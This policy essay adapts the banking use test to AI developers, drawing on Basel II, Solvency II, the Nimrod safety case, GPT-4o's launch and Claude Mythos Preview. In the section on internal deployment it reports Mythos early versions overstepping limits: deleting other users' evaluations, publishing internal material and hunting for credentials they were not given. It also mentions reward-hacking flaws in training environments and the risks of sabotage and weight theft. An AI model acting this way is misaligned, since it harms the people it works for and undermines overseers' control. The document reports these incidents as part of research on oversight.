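# Requiring that AI developers' risk assessments govern their release decisions

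## The use test for banks and the documents AI developers publish

The use test is a condition in international banking rules. A bank may calculate how much capital it must hold from its own risk estimates only if it also uses those estimates to run its business. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and banking authorities that writes standards for national regulators to adopt, included the test in Basel II, the accord it issued in 2004. Solvency II, the European insurance law, has a similar condition for insurers that rely on their own models.

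Companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish risk assessments that describe what a model can do, how it might contribute to a catastrophe and what they have done about it. They present these assessments as a basis for decisions about training, safeguards and release. No published proposal appears to apply the banking rule to AI developers by name, so what follows is an adaptation. When a firm that knows far more than its regulator submits a reassuring estimate, the regulator has to judge whether anyone inside the firm relies on it. Bank supervisors have worked on this problem for two decades, and AI regulators are only starting to face it.

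### Why a bank would want a low number

Every year, some borrowers fail to repay their loans. A bank can forecast its average loss fairly well, and it covers this "expected loss" through the interest it charges and through provisions, which are sums set aside against bad loans. In a bad year, losses run far above the average, and capital (roughly, the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners and need not be paid back) is meant to absorb the excess. A bank could in theory hold enough capital to survive the failure of every loan at once, but that would tie up enormous sums to guard against something that almost never happens. Supervisors instead accept a small probability of insolvency, and the rules set capital to match it. In Basel II, that probability is one in a thousand per year.

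Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval supplies the main inputs to this calculation itself. There are three, and the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines them. Probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers in a rating grade that the bank expects to default within a year. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount a borrower will owe at that moment, including credit lines the borrower has yet to draw. Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of that amount the bank will not get back. All IRB banks estimate PD, and banks on the "advanced" version of the approach estimate the other two as well. Expected loss is the product:

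EL = PD × EAD × LGD

Take a one-year loan of $1 million with a PD of 1 per cent and an LGD of 45 per cent. The expected loss is $4,500. To get from there to capital, the Committee's formula converts the ordinary PD into the default rate one would see in a very bad year, multiplies by LGD and takes off the expected loss, which the bank should already have covered. For a one-year loan, capital as a share of EAD is

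K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

where N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and R measures how closely the fortunes of borrowers move with the economy as a whole. If R is 0.2, the PD of 1 per cent turns into a bad-year default rate of about 14.6 per cent, and the bank must hold about $61,000 against the loan. Now let the bank report a PD of half a per cent. The requirement falls to about $38,700, and nothing about the borrower has changed. (For corporate loans the actual rules raise R a little as PD falls, which softens the effect without removing it.)

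Banks have a motive to want the second figure because, as the Basel Committee put it, reducing capital frees up resources for profitable investments. Among 400 borrowers, a PD of 0.5 per cent means two defaults a year and a PD of 1 per cent means four, and a few years of records will not settle which is right. A bank can therefore reach the figure it wants without lying, by choosing which years to count or how to group borrowers. Economists have since looked for signs of this in the numbers banks report.

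### Paragraph 444

Paragraph 444 of the comprehensive version of the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006) sets out the use test. A bank's internal ratings and its default and loss estimates "must play an essential role" in approving credit, managing risk, allocating capital inside the bank, and corporate governance. A rating system is not acceptable if the bank designed it exclusively to qualify for the IRB approach and uses its estimates "only to provide IRB inputs".

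The paragraph also concedes that banks will not necessarily use exactly the same estimates for capital and for everything else. This concession matters as much as the ban. For example, the PD in the capital formula covers one year, but a bank pricing a ten-year loan needs to know the chance of default over all ten years, so using the one-year figure would be bad practice. Where the estimates differ, the bank must document the differences and show its supervisor that they are reasonable.

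Paragraph 445 also requires a bank to have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it qualifies, so it cannot build one for the application and promise to start using it afterwards. The current standard (Basel Committee, 2022) keeps both rules almost word for word.

### What the Committee meant by use

"Essential" is a vague word, and in September 2006 the Basel Committee issued a five-page newsletter, *The IRB Use Test*, to explain it. An earlier draft of the accord had contained detailed, prescriptive language on internal use. The Committee had replaced it with a general principle because it accepted that the estimates a bank uses for capital and those it uses internally can differ for good reasons.

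The newsletter gives two reasons for the test. First, supervisors who cannot re-estimate thousands of default probabilities can place more trust in figures that the bank relies on when its own money is at stake. Second, a bank that produces figures only for the regulator is tempted to aim for low capital requirements instead of accuracy, and has little reason to keep the figures up to date. Internal use creates what the Committee calls an "automatic incentive" to maintain the systems behind the data.

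The Committee did not work through an example, but the $1 million loan shows how the incentive would operate. Suppose the true PD is 1 per cent and the bank reports 0.5 per cent. If lending officers price with the reported figure, they will charge borrowers $2,250 a year for an expected loss of $4,500. The understatement saves capital but loses money on every such loan, and somebody in the bank will eventually ask why. If the officers instead price with a private figure of 1 per cent, the bank keeps both its margin and its capital saving, which is what the use test exists to prevent.

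A bank's use of its own estimates can reassure the supervisor without making those estimates better. A bank might sincerely rely on a poor estimate for years, particularly in a long boom when few borrowers default, so its reliance would be weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The Committee seems to have recognized this, since it called the test a "necessary supplement" to validation, the separate process of checking estimates for accuracy.

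Where should a supervisor look? The Basel Committee named three areas in which use ought to be visible:

- strategy and planning, such as decisions on acquisitions, new lines of business and where to put capital;
- the measurement and management of credit exposure, which takes in loan approval, pricing, limits, provisions and even staff pay;
- reporting, meaning the flow of information about credit risk to the rest of the organisation.

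A gap in one area does not mean the bank fails the test, but the supervisor may ask for an explanation or start to doubt the quality of the estimates. Reporting seems to be the weakest evidence of the three, because a bank can include a PD in its monthly report to the board without using it in any lending decision. It is much harder to fake a credit limit that tightens when the PD rises.

The first of four principles puts the burden of proof on the bank. The bank must identify the processes in which its estimates play an essential role, provide evidence of that role, and make clear whether it uses the estimates directly, in a derived form or only in part. The Committee expected most of this evidence to come from the bank's normal documentation and did not want a separate set of records.

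The next principle requires a bank's use of its estimates to be "sufficiently material to result in continuous pressure on the quality" of those estimates. The Committee also explained that an "essential" role "does not necessarily mean an exclusive or primary role in all relevant processes". A bank can still pass if a loan officer turns down a company with an excellent rating because the finance director has just resigned, or lends to one with a mediocre rating because the collateral is good, but it can't pass if its officers never look at the ratings. The Committee's examples of what should worry a supervisor include estimates that rest on poorer data than the bank uses for its own purposes, a decline in accuracy that internal processes would be unlikely to catch, and a rating system whose design yields low capital requirements at odds with how the bank itself measures credit risk.

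According to the newsletter, a supervisor should also expect to find evidence of "internal challenges" in a bank that passes, meaning that people who had to work with the estimates disputed them. This is perhaps the newsletter's most useful idea. Lending officers will complain if they lose business because of a probability of default they think is too high. If nobody has ever complained, the estimates may not be affecting anyone's work.

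Under the third principle, a bank can meet the purposes of the test by showing that its internal figures are consistent with its regulatory ones and giving a real business reason for any differences. The figures need not be equal, but they need a traceable link, such as common underlying data, the same IT systems or similar validation methods. The ten-year loan easily meets this standard. A gap that the bank cannot explain casts doubt on whether its management takes the estimates seriously.

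Under the last principle, use in an important decision counts for more than use in a minor one. The more "important, pervasive and granular" the use, the more likely someone is to challenge the number. Supervisors should judge the bank as a whole, so a shortfall in one process does not by itself mean that the bank has failed the test.

The use test sets no figure for how much use is enough, and the Committee said openly that supervisors would often need considerable judgement. The test can probably catch a sham rating system that only the compliance department uses, but it is presumably less likely to catch a bank that uses its estimates everywhere and gives them slightly less weight than it claims.

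Regulators have nonetheless kept the use test. The consolidated guidelines in the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (1 January 2026) carry over the reasons, the three areas and the four principles with little change beyond new numbers. But regulators do not rely on the test alone. The later Basel III reforms added an output floor, which *Basel III Finally Finalized*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes as a backstop that limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using internal models. This limit applies however sincerely a bank uses its estimates.

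### What AI developers publish

AI developers have no capital requirement for this kind of risk. They instead publish a set of documents, most only a few years old, which a newcomer can easily mix up.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will look for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the frameworks for their own rules. Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says stronger safeguards are called for. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly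 help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company lists the protections it plans to maintain for this threshold, including classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users, and security measures.

The frameworks use similar terms but differ in substance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that most include some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. But xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others, and NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risks.

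A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it put in place. A risk report appears periodically and gives the developer's overall judgement. Anthropic began requiring risk reports in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Under the current text, they must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might pose a threat, and the active safeguards fit together. They should also give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review the reports.

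A case from that same month shows how these documents connect. Anthropic's framework at the time required a detailed safety argument, an "affirmative case", for any model past a certain threshold in automating AI research. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it had found Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, so the requirement did not apply. The entry also mentions the warning in the model's system card that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic had therefore promised, separately from the framework, to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

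A bank examiner would recognise the estimate, the threshold, the finding about which side of the threshold the model falls on, and the consequence. But the log does not show how the finding affected the release. The public version of the sabotage report appeared after the system card. The people who approved the model may well have seen an internal version first, or they may have approved the model before the report was written. The published documents would be the same either way.

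Applying the use test to an AI developer means checking whether anyone at the company bases decisions on these documents. Outside reviewers have found this hard to determine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that readers can hardly predict what a company will do or judge later whether it kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject does not fully explain the low scores. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, credited five large developers with fuller frameworks but still found "weak teeth", with some lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits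 or clear authority over decisions.

Vagueness does not prove that a company ignores its own assessments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi, a critic of that revision, describes flexibility as the basic principle of its design but still expects the policy and its risk reports to have some influence on what Anthropic does. Some influence might even be enough under the Basel wording, which does not require a primary role. But a bank has to demonstrate that influence to an examiner with access to its files, whereas people reading a system card have only what the developer published in it.

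A loan officer can use a borrower's probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) directly to price a loan. Most of what AI developers had published by late 2025 did not contain comparable estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that public attempts at estimating risk were largely limited to measuring what models can do. The paper treats a capability score as an input to a risk model, because the score leaves out who might misuse the model, against what target and by what route, and so does not provide the likelihood and harm that a decision needs. Such a score is closer to a borrower's accounts than to a PD. Anthropic has since described its risk reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, which would be a step towards what banks do if the numbers are likelihoods of harm.

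Like banks, AI developers have an incentive to understate risk. A low probability of default (PD) reduces the capital a bank must hold, and a finding that a model falls below a threshold can spare a developer the cost of stronger safeguards and a delay to the model's release. The table compares the main parts of the banking arrangement with their closest equivalents at AI developers.

| In a bank on the IRB approach | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer |
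|---|---|
| PD, LGD and exposure at default | Mostly capability test results; no standard estimate of likelihood and loss |
| Rating system | The tests and threat analysis in the safety framework |
| Capital requirement that rises with estimated risk | Stronger safeguards past a capability threshold; no formula and no sum of money |
| Credit approval | The decision to release a model, or to start using it inside the company |
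| Comparison of estimates with realised defaults | No counterpart for catastrophes, which have no track record to compare |
| Internal audit at least once a year | External review of risk reports at Anthropic; uneven elsewhere |
| Three years of use before approval | No counterpart |
| Output floor | No counterpart |

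## What it means for an assessment to govern a decision

A bank examiner can judge whether ratings play an "essential role" by reading through loan files. An AI developer makes only a few large release decisions a year, and usually the tests turn up nothing disqualifying and the company releases the model. An observer learns very little from such cases about how the assessment affected the decision. A test for AI developers therefore needs a more exact term than "essential", and "govern" can be that term once it is defined.

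Four house buyers might each use a structural survey differently. The first signed the contract last week and wants a survey to reassure her parents, so it justifies a choice she has already made. The second gets a survey because his mortgage lender requires one, and he files it unread. The third gives the survey some weight, along with the garden and the journey to work, so it informs her choice. Only the fourth buyer's survey governs the purchase, because he makes his offer conditional on it and will pull out if the surveyor finds subsidence.

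If the house is sound, all four buyers end up with the same house and the same survey report. A survey that found defects would show the difference between them, but most houses are sound.

### Four conditions

An assessment governs a decision when all of the following hold:

1. The company carries out the assessment before it commits itself to the decision.
2. The assessment reaches the people who decide, in a form they understand and in time for them to act on it.
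3. A different finding, which the assessors had a real chance of making, would have led those people to a different choice.
4. If they depart from what the assessment indicates, they record their reasons and can show them to someone entitled to ask.

When a company commits to a release matters more than the date on the approval form. A company that has announced a launch date and promised the model to customers has largely decided to release it, even if nobody has signed anything.

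The requirement that a different finding would have changed the choice carries the most weight, and it is easy to set too high or too low. It can't mean that every different finding would change the decision, because nobody should cancel a release over one extra point on a benchmark. Nor is it enough that some imaginable finding would, since almost any company would stop if its tests showed that the model was about to cause a disaster. The finding has to be one that might really have turned up. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that an assessment changes a release decision is roughly

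P(change) = P(danger) × P(tests reveal it) × P(company acts on it)

where each probability assumes the one before it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the company would certainly hold the model back if it knew. Perfect tests would then change the outcome in one release out of ten. Hurried tests that catch half the cases would change it in one out of twenty. If the company would release the model regardless, the figure is zero however good the tests are. Validation deals mainly with the middle term and the use test with the last one, although a rushed timetable can damage both.

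As under the Basel test, other considerations can override the assessment. But managers who decide that a model's benefits outweigh a risk the assessors found must explain why, and this requirement is the main difference between governing a decision and informing it. The buyer who merely weighed her survey against the garden doesn't have to explain her choice to anyone.

Like the use test, the definition cannot pick up an assessment that governs and is wrong.

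### What EU insurers have to show

European insurance law comes closer to this definition than the Basel text does. Under Article 120 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the Solvency II directive, an insurer that sets its capital with its own model must demonstrate that the model "is widely used in and plays an important role in" its system of governance, including risk management, decision-making and the allocation of capital. "Important" sounds weaker than Basel's "essential", but Article 226 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) makes the requirement more specific by listing nine conditions that an insurer must meet before its model counts as widely used.

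One of the nine conditions requires the insurer to use the model to assess, where material, how "potential decisions" would affect its risk profile, including the expected profit or loss and how much that might vary. The assessment therefore comes while the firm can still drop the decision. Another condition is that the model's measurements and rankings of risk "trigger risk management actions where relevant". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring that findings change what the firm does, but it doesn't quite require it, because a result can trigger an action that the firm would have taken anyway.

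The insurer's governing body must regularly discuss and review the model's results. Under Article 225, its members must also be able to show the supervisor that they understand how the model works, what its limitations are, and which risks it does not cover. Executives need a more detailed understanding of the parts that concern their own area. A director of an AI company who could say only that the company's AI model had passed its tests would fall far short of this standard.

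Article 224 adds that the model's outputs must be detailed enough to play an important role in management decisions. At a minimum, they must distinguish between lines of business, categories of risk and major business units. The AI equivalent would presumably be an assessment that separates kinds of harm and ways of releasing a model. A finding that overall risk is low does not help a developer choose between opening a model to the public and offering it to a few dozen selected firms. Article 120 also requires insurers to run the capital calculation about as often as they use the model for other purposes. By the same logic, a developer that ships a significant update every month but assesses risk twice a year makes most of its decisions without a current assessment.

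Article 223 treats departures differently from the fourth condition in the definition. When the supervisor asks, insurers must explain any decision not to use the model for some part of their governance, "particularly in the coverage of any material risks". This duty applies to ongoing gaps in the model's use, not to individual decisions that go against the model. It also extends to risks the model never covered, for which the definition has no equivalent requirement.

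Insurers have an easier job than AI developers because their risk models produce sums of money. A firm can add a proposed acquisition to its model and run the calculation again. A developer comparing two ways of releasing an AI model usually has to reason about them in words.

### The Nimrod safety case

Some industries have for decades required a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. One of the best-documented failures involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped, most probably during air-to-air refuelling, and reached a hot-air pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the loss partly to the aircraft's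 safety case.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence project team finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so the exercise became a matter of ticking boxes. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open, including the one involving the hot pipe. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. The team later rated the pipe hazard "Tolerable". (BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human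 Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.)

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in this. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that very few personnel at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the UK's military air safety regulator, the full document was accessible from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. The case contained errors that a crew member or mechanic could have spotted. It wrongly listed a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment where the fire broke out, and it treated the hot pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, when crews used it routinely throughout flight.

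The safety case failed nearly every part of the definition. The people responsible had decided on the conclusion before the analysis began. The document did not reach the crews, and some of those who approved it had not read it. A long list of open hazards changed nothing. Yet the decision to keep flying agreed with the assessment, which rated the fatal hazard tolerable, so an auditor who checked only whether decisions matched the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. Haddon-Cave criticised safety case audits for examining the process and ignoring the substance.

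He also endorsed a point from two University of York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that the focus should be on deciding which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing them. Kelly had warned against what he called the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write once the design is final. If the analysis then uncovers a serious problem, redesign may be too expensive, so they look for reasons why the flaw is acceptable. Kelly advised starting early enough that the analysis could still change the design.

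AI developers could fall into a similar habit, even without a 30-year flying record. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it easier to assume that the next one will be fine, and to treat the assessment as a record of what everyone already believes.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but much of the launch's internal timetable became public, which is rare. The main account is a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried in full. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework for safety. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing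 began.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that this was not the best way to do it. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether doing the tests in a week mattered.

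The party has received more attention than it deserves. It shows that people expected the model to pass, as did many of the employees who objected to the process, and a company can cancel a party or hold it for something else. The launch date is better evidence that the assessment did not govern the release, because the date limited how long the assessment could take, instead of depending on how long the assessment took.

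The preparedness team member also said that in April company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed on a fallback plan to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This less noticed detail counts in OpenAI's favour because, on this account, managers had decided in advance how to respond to a bad result, which most published frameworks don't specify. But the plan kept the launch and changed only the version, so the tests could determine which model OpenAI released, though perhaps not when it released it.

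A reader could not have learned any of this from the published record. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, about three months after the launch. It states that only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards can be deployed, and reports that GPT-4o scored low in three of the framework's four categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. It also records that the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on these risks, reviewed the evaluations. The Post reports that staff had warned this group it would have limited time to analyse the results. External testers kept working until late June, after the launch, but this may not mean much because the system card concentrates on voice and OpenAI had held some features back.

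On these facts, GPT-4o arguably passes, but only just. OpenAI ran the tests before the launch, sent the results to an advisory group, and had a plan in case they were bad. It is less clear whether a single week was long enough to find a problem, and whether OpenAI would then have considered it properly. If the tests were as thorough as the company maintained, the assessment governed the choice of version. If the rush made testers likely to miss something, the fallback plan was less useful. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, complained to the Post more generally that there were no meaningful assurances that companies were following their internal policies.

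### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The Nimrod and GPT-4o cases both raise the worry that an organisation went ahead regardless of its risk assessment. Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Mythos Preview, holding the model back when its framework did not require it to.

Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, and published its system card on 7 April 2026. It gave partner organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the decision was largely due to the model's hacking ability. In testing, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Outside testers reported that it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than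 ten hours. It failed some other tests, including one on a simulated industrial network.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision to restrict access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The section on the policy concludes that catastrophic risk remains low. It covers four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks have a separate section. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that the risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. This resembles the assessment that Article 226 requires of insurers, because it examines a decision the firm might take. Anthropic's assessment gave no reason for restricting access.

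Readers have disagreed about how to interpret the footnote. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the reading that the policy had "failed to gate this release", and argued instead that Anthropic saw a specific threat from the model, of a kind the policy does not address. Both readings can be right, since the policy did not stop the release and did not cover the danger.

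If "assessment" means the cyber findings, it seems to have governed the decision to restrict the model's release. Anthropic ran the tests first, the people deciding knew the results, and the company wrote that it had made the decision "based on these findings". It had never before published a system card for a model without also putting the model on general sale, which suggests that less striking results would have led to an ordinary release. It also gave its reasons publicly. All of this rests on Anthropic's own account, which is at least specific, although its use of the word "largely" leaves room for other motives.

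If "assessment" means the verdicts under the policy, the answer is less obvious, though the restriction still doesn't look like a failure. A finding of low risk removes an objection to release but doesn't oblige the company to release anything, so on this view Anthropic did not depart from its assessment. On 2 April, five days before the system card appeared, Anthropic had also clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause development or take other measures the policy does not require.

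The framework's coverage should concern a supervisor, because the analysis that most changed the company's behaviour was outside the framework that is supposed to guide such decisions. Nobody hid the analysis, and it favoured more caution, so this is not the private second set of figures that worries bank supervisors. But an insurer in that position would have to explain under Article 223 why its official model left out a material risk. Anthropic could reasonably answer that no list of dangers drawn up in advance will be complete, and that a company that acted only on listed dangers would have put Mythos Preview on sale. That answer defends the decision better than it defends the framework, which a developer can amend once it knows about the omission.

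A narrower dispute concerns timing. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic probably broke its policy by letting its launch partners use the model for several weeks before it published the required discussion of how Mythos Preview changed its earlier risk analysis. This depends on whether the partners' access counted as public deployment, which the policy did not define, as the post points out. Even if publication was late, the assessment itself may not have been, since Anthropic may have had the analysis internally. The post also observes that the policy gave the company 30 days to publish after "determining" that a model in internal use posed significant extra risk, but set no deadline for making that determination. Without a deadline, the policy cannot guarantee that the assessment comes first. However, worrying early signs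 in training did lead Anthropic to arrange a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before it opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February.

The Mythos decision therefore passes, but with a reservation about the framework, because unwritten judgement is hard to predict. An outsider who had read the policy in March 2026 could not have worked out that Anthropic would withhold a model over its hacking ability, or how capable the next model would need to be for the company to do it again. The system card partly fixes this. Anthropic wrote that, for future models on general release with strong cyber capabilities, it plans to block uses such as developing computer worms and, in many or most cases, riskier requests with some legitimate purpose, such as writing exploits. An examiner can check later releases against that plan, which the policy alone would not have allowed.

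## Which decisions the assessment should govern

Outsiders mostly see the decision to release a model publicly, and the disputes over GPT-4o and Mythos Preview were both about that decision. By then the developer has already made several other decisions about the model, some of them harder to undo than a product launch. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic renamed its "Release decision process" section, partly because the assessment also informs whether and how to continue training. A use test for AI developers therefore needs a list of decisions, with a rough account of what could change each one and whether anyone has assessed the model by then.

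### From training to withdrawal

A developer decides whether to start a training run and then whether to continue it. A forecast that the finished model will have a dangerous ability could change either decision. At the start the developer has no model to test, so the forecast has to come from earlier or smaller ones. Anthropic's older rules emphasized this stage. GovAI notes that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. From October 2024, a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of later improvements also triggered a comprehensive assessment. The current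 version of the policy has no trigger tied to the size of a training run.

Anthropic does make narrower checks before training. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, it inspects its training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, for flaws that would reward cheating. It fixed numerous flaws this way and missed others. Such findings change the tasks, but probably not whether training goes ahead.

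First internal deployment is when staff begin to use the model for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists ways this can be riskier than a public launch. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model read its private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. If there is evidence that the model works around restrictions or hides its actions, the developer could delay internal deployment or give the model fewer permissions. Risk assessment tends to be limited at this point. Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as the tests it ran during training suggested the version was ready.

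Internal use of a model rarely expands on a single date. The model passes from a few testers to most of the staff, then from answering questions to running unattended for hours, and eventually to doing part of the company's AI research. The company might discover that the model could sabotage work without anyone noticing, or that it speeds up research so much that other precautions fall behind. By then the company knows more from logs and user reports than it did on the first day, but it may have no occasion to act on what it has learned. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to others, with no release cycle to make anyone stop and review.

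Developers have more evidence when they choose safeguards, since they design many of their tests to inform that choice. A test might show that a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, or a tester might find a way around the filter meant to prevent this. Developers can also apply safeguards while a finding is still uncertain. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but applied strong filters anyway.

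A developer can also open a model to a few users before everyone else. The assessment is incomplete at that point because early access is partly a way to collect evidence. Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement for the Mythos model, in which Anthropic proposed to start with a small group and said it wanted to understand the risks "even beyond what we learn in our own testing". According to the draft, the model was also expensive to run, so caution was probably not the only reason for starting small. The early users' experience could change the plan, provided the developer has not already fixed the date of the next stage.

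The assessment is usually most complete when the developer decides on public release. A developer can delay a launch because it has found danger or because it cannot rule danger out. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

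After release, the developer keeps adjusting the safeguards. It may loosen a filter that blocks harmless questions, or tighten one that users have learned to evade. The existing assessment describes the safeguards as they were before these changes, and sometimes it is wrong even about those. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed this in a risk report that August, so until then anyone who relied on the filters covering all use was mistaken.

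Deciding whether to withdraw a released model requires an up-to-date assessment. A serious incident or proof that the safeguards no longer work could prompt withdrawal. Periodic reports suit this decision better than most because they cover models already on the market. However, while a company can close its own service, it can't recall model weights that a thief has copied.

### Six weeks inside the company

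A risk assessment required only for public release would have come after Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. In that time the company deployed it widely for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, in some settings without frequent human involvement.

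Before those weeks began, Anthropic ran the 24-hour review. It kept the model out of its agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer as well as answer questions, and allowed only a small group to test it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

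On paper, this meets most of the conditions for an assessment that governs. It came before the decision, it reached the people deciding, and they could have said no. Its weakness was the middle term of the earlier formula, the chance that tests reveal a danger. Long unattended sessions are hard to simulate in a day, and the worst behaviour is rare, so a short test is likely to miss it. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it took down every user's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material on a public site. Some versions searched computer memory for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. Anthropic concluded that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, and that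 the company had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

None of this caused a catastrophe, and the company judged the risk manageable. But a test at release would come too late for some kinds of harm. Public release exposes a model to strangers who might misuse it, whereas internal use puts the model itself close to the company's code, training data and weights. If a model planted a flaw in that code, or altered the data for training its successor, deciding later not to release it would not undo the damage. Anthropic's policy describes a further danger, that models used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate the evidence about whether their successors are safe.

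A risk assessment required only before release would miss models that are never released. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were heavily using an internal model, called Model 2, for coding and data generation, and that it had no plans to release it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Such a pause does not by itself stop internal use, and a release test covers less as a company keeps more of its strongest models internal.

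### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is one of the few frameworks with detailed rules on timing. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, independent of releases. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, but covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, that includes any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Between reports, the company must produce separate "off-cycle" analyses of some models.

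| Decision | What Anthropic must publish under version 3.4 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a training run | Nothing about the particular run | No deadline |
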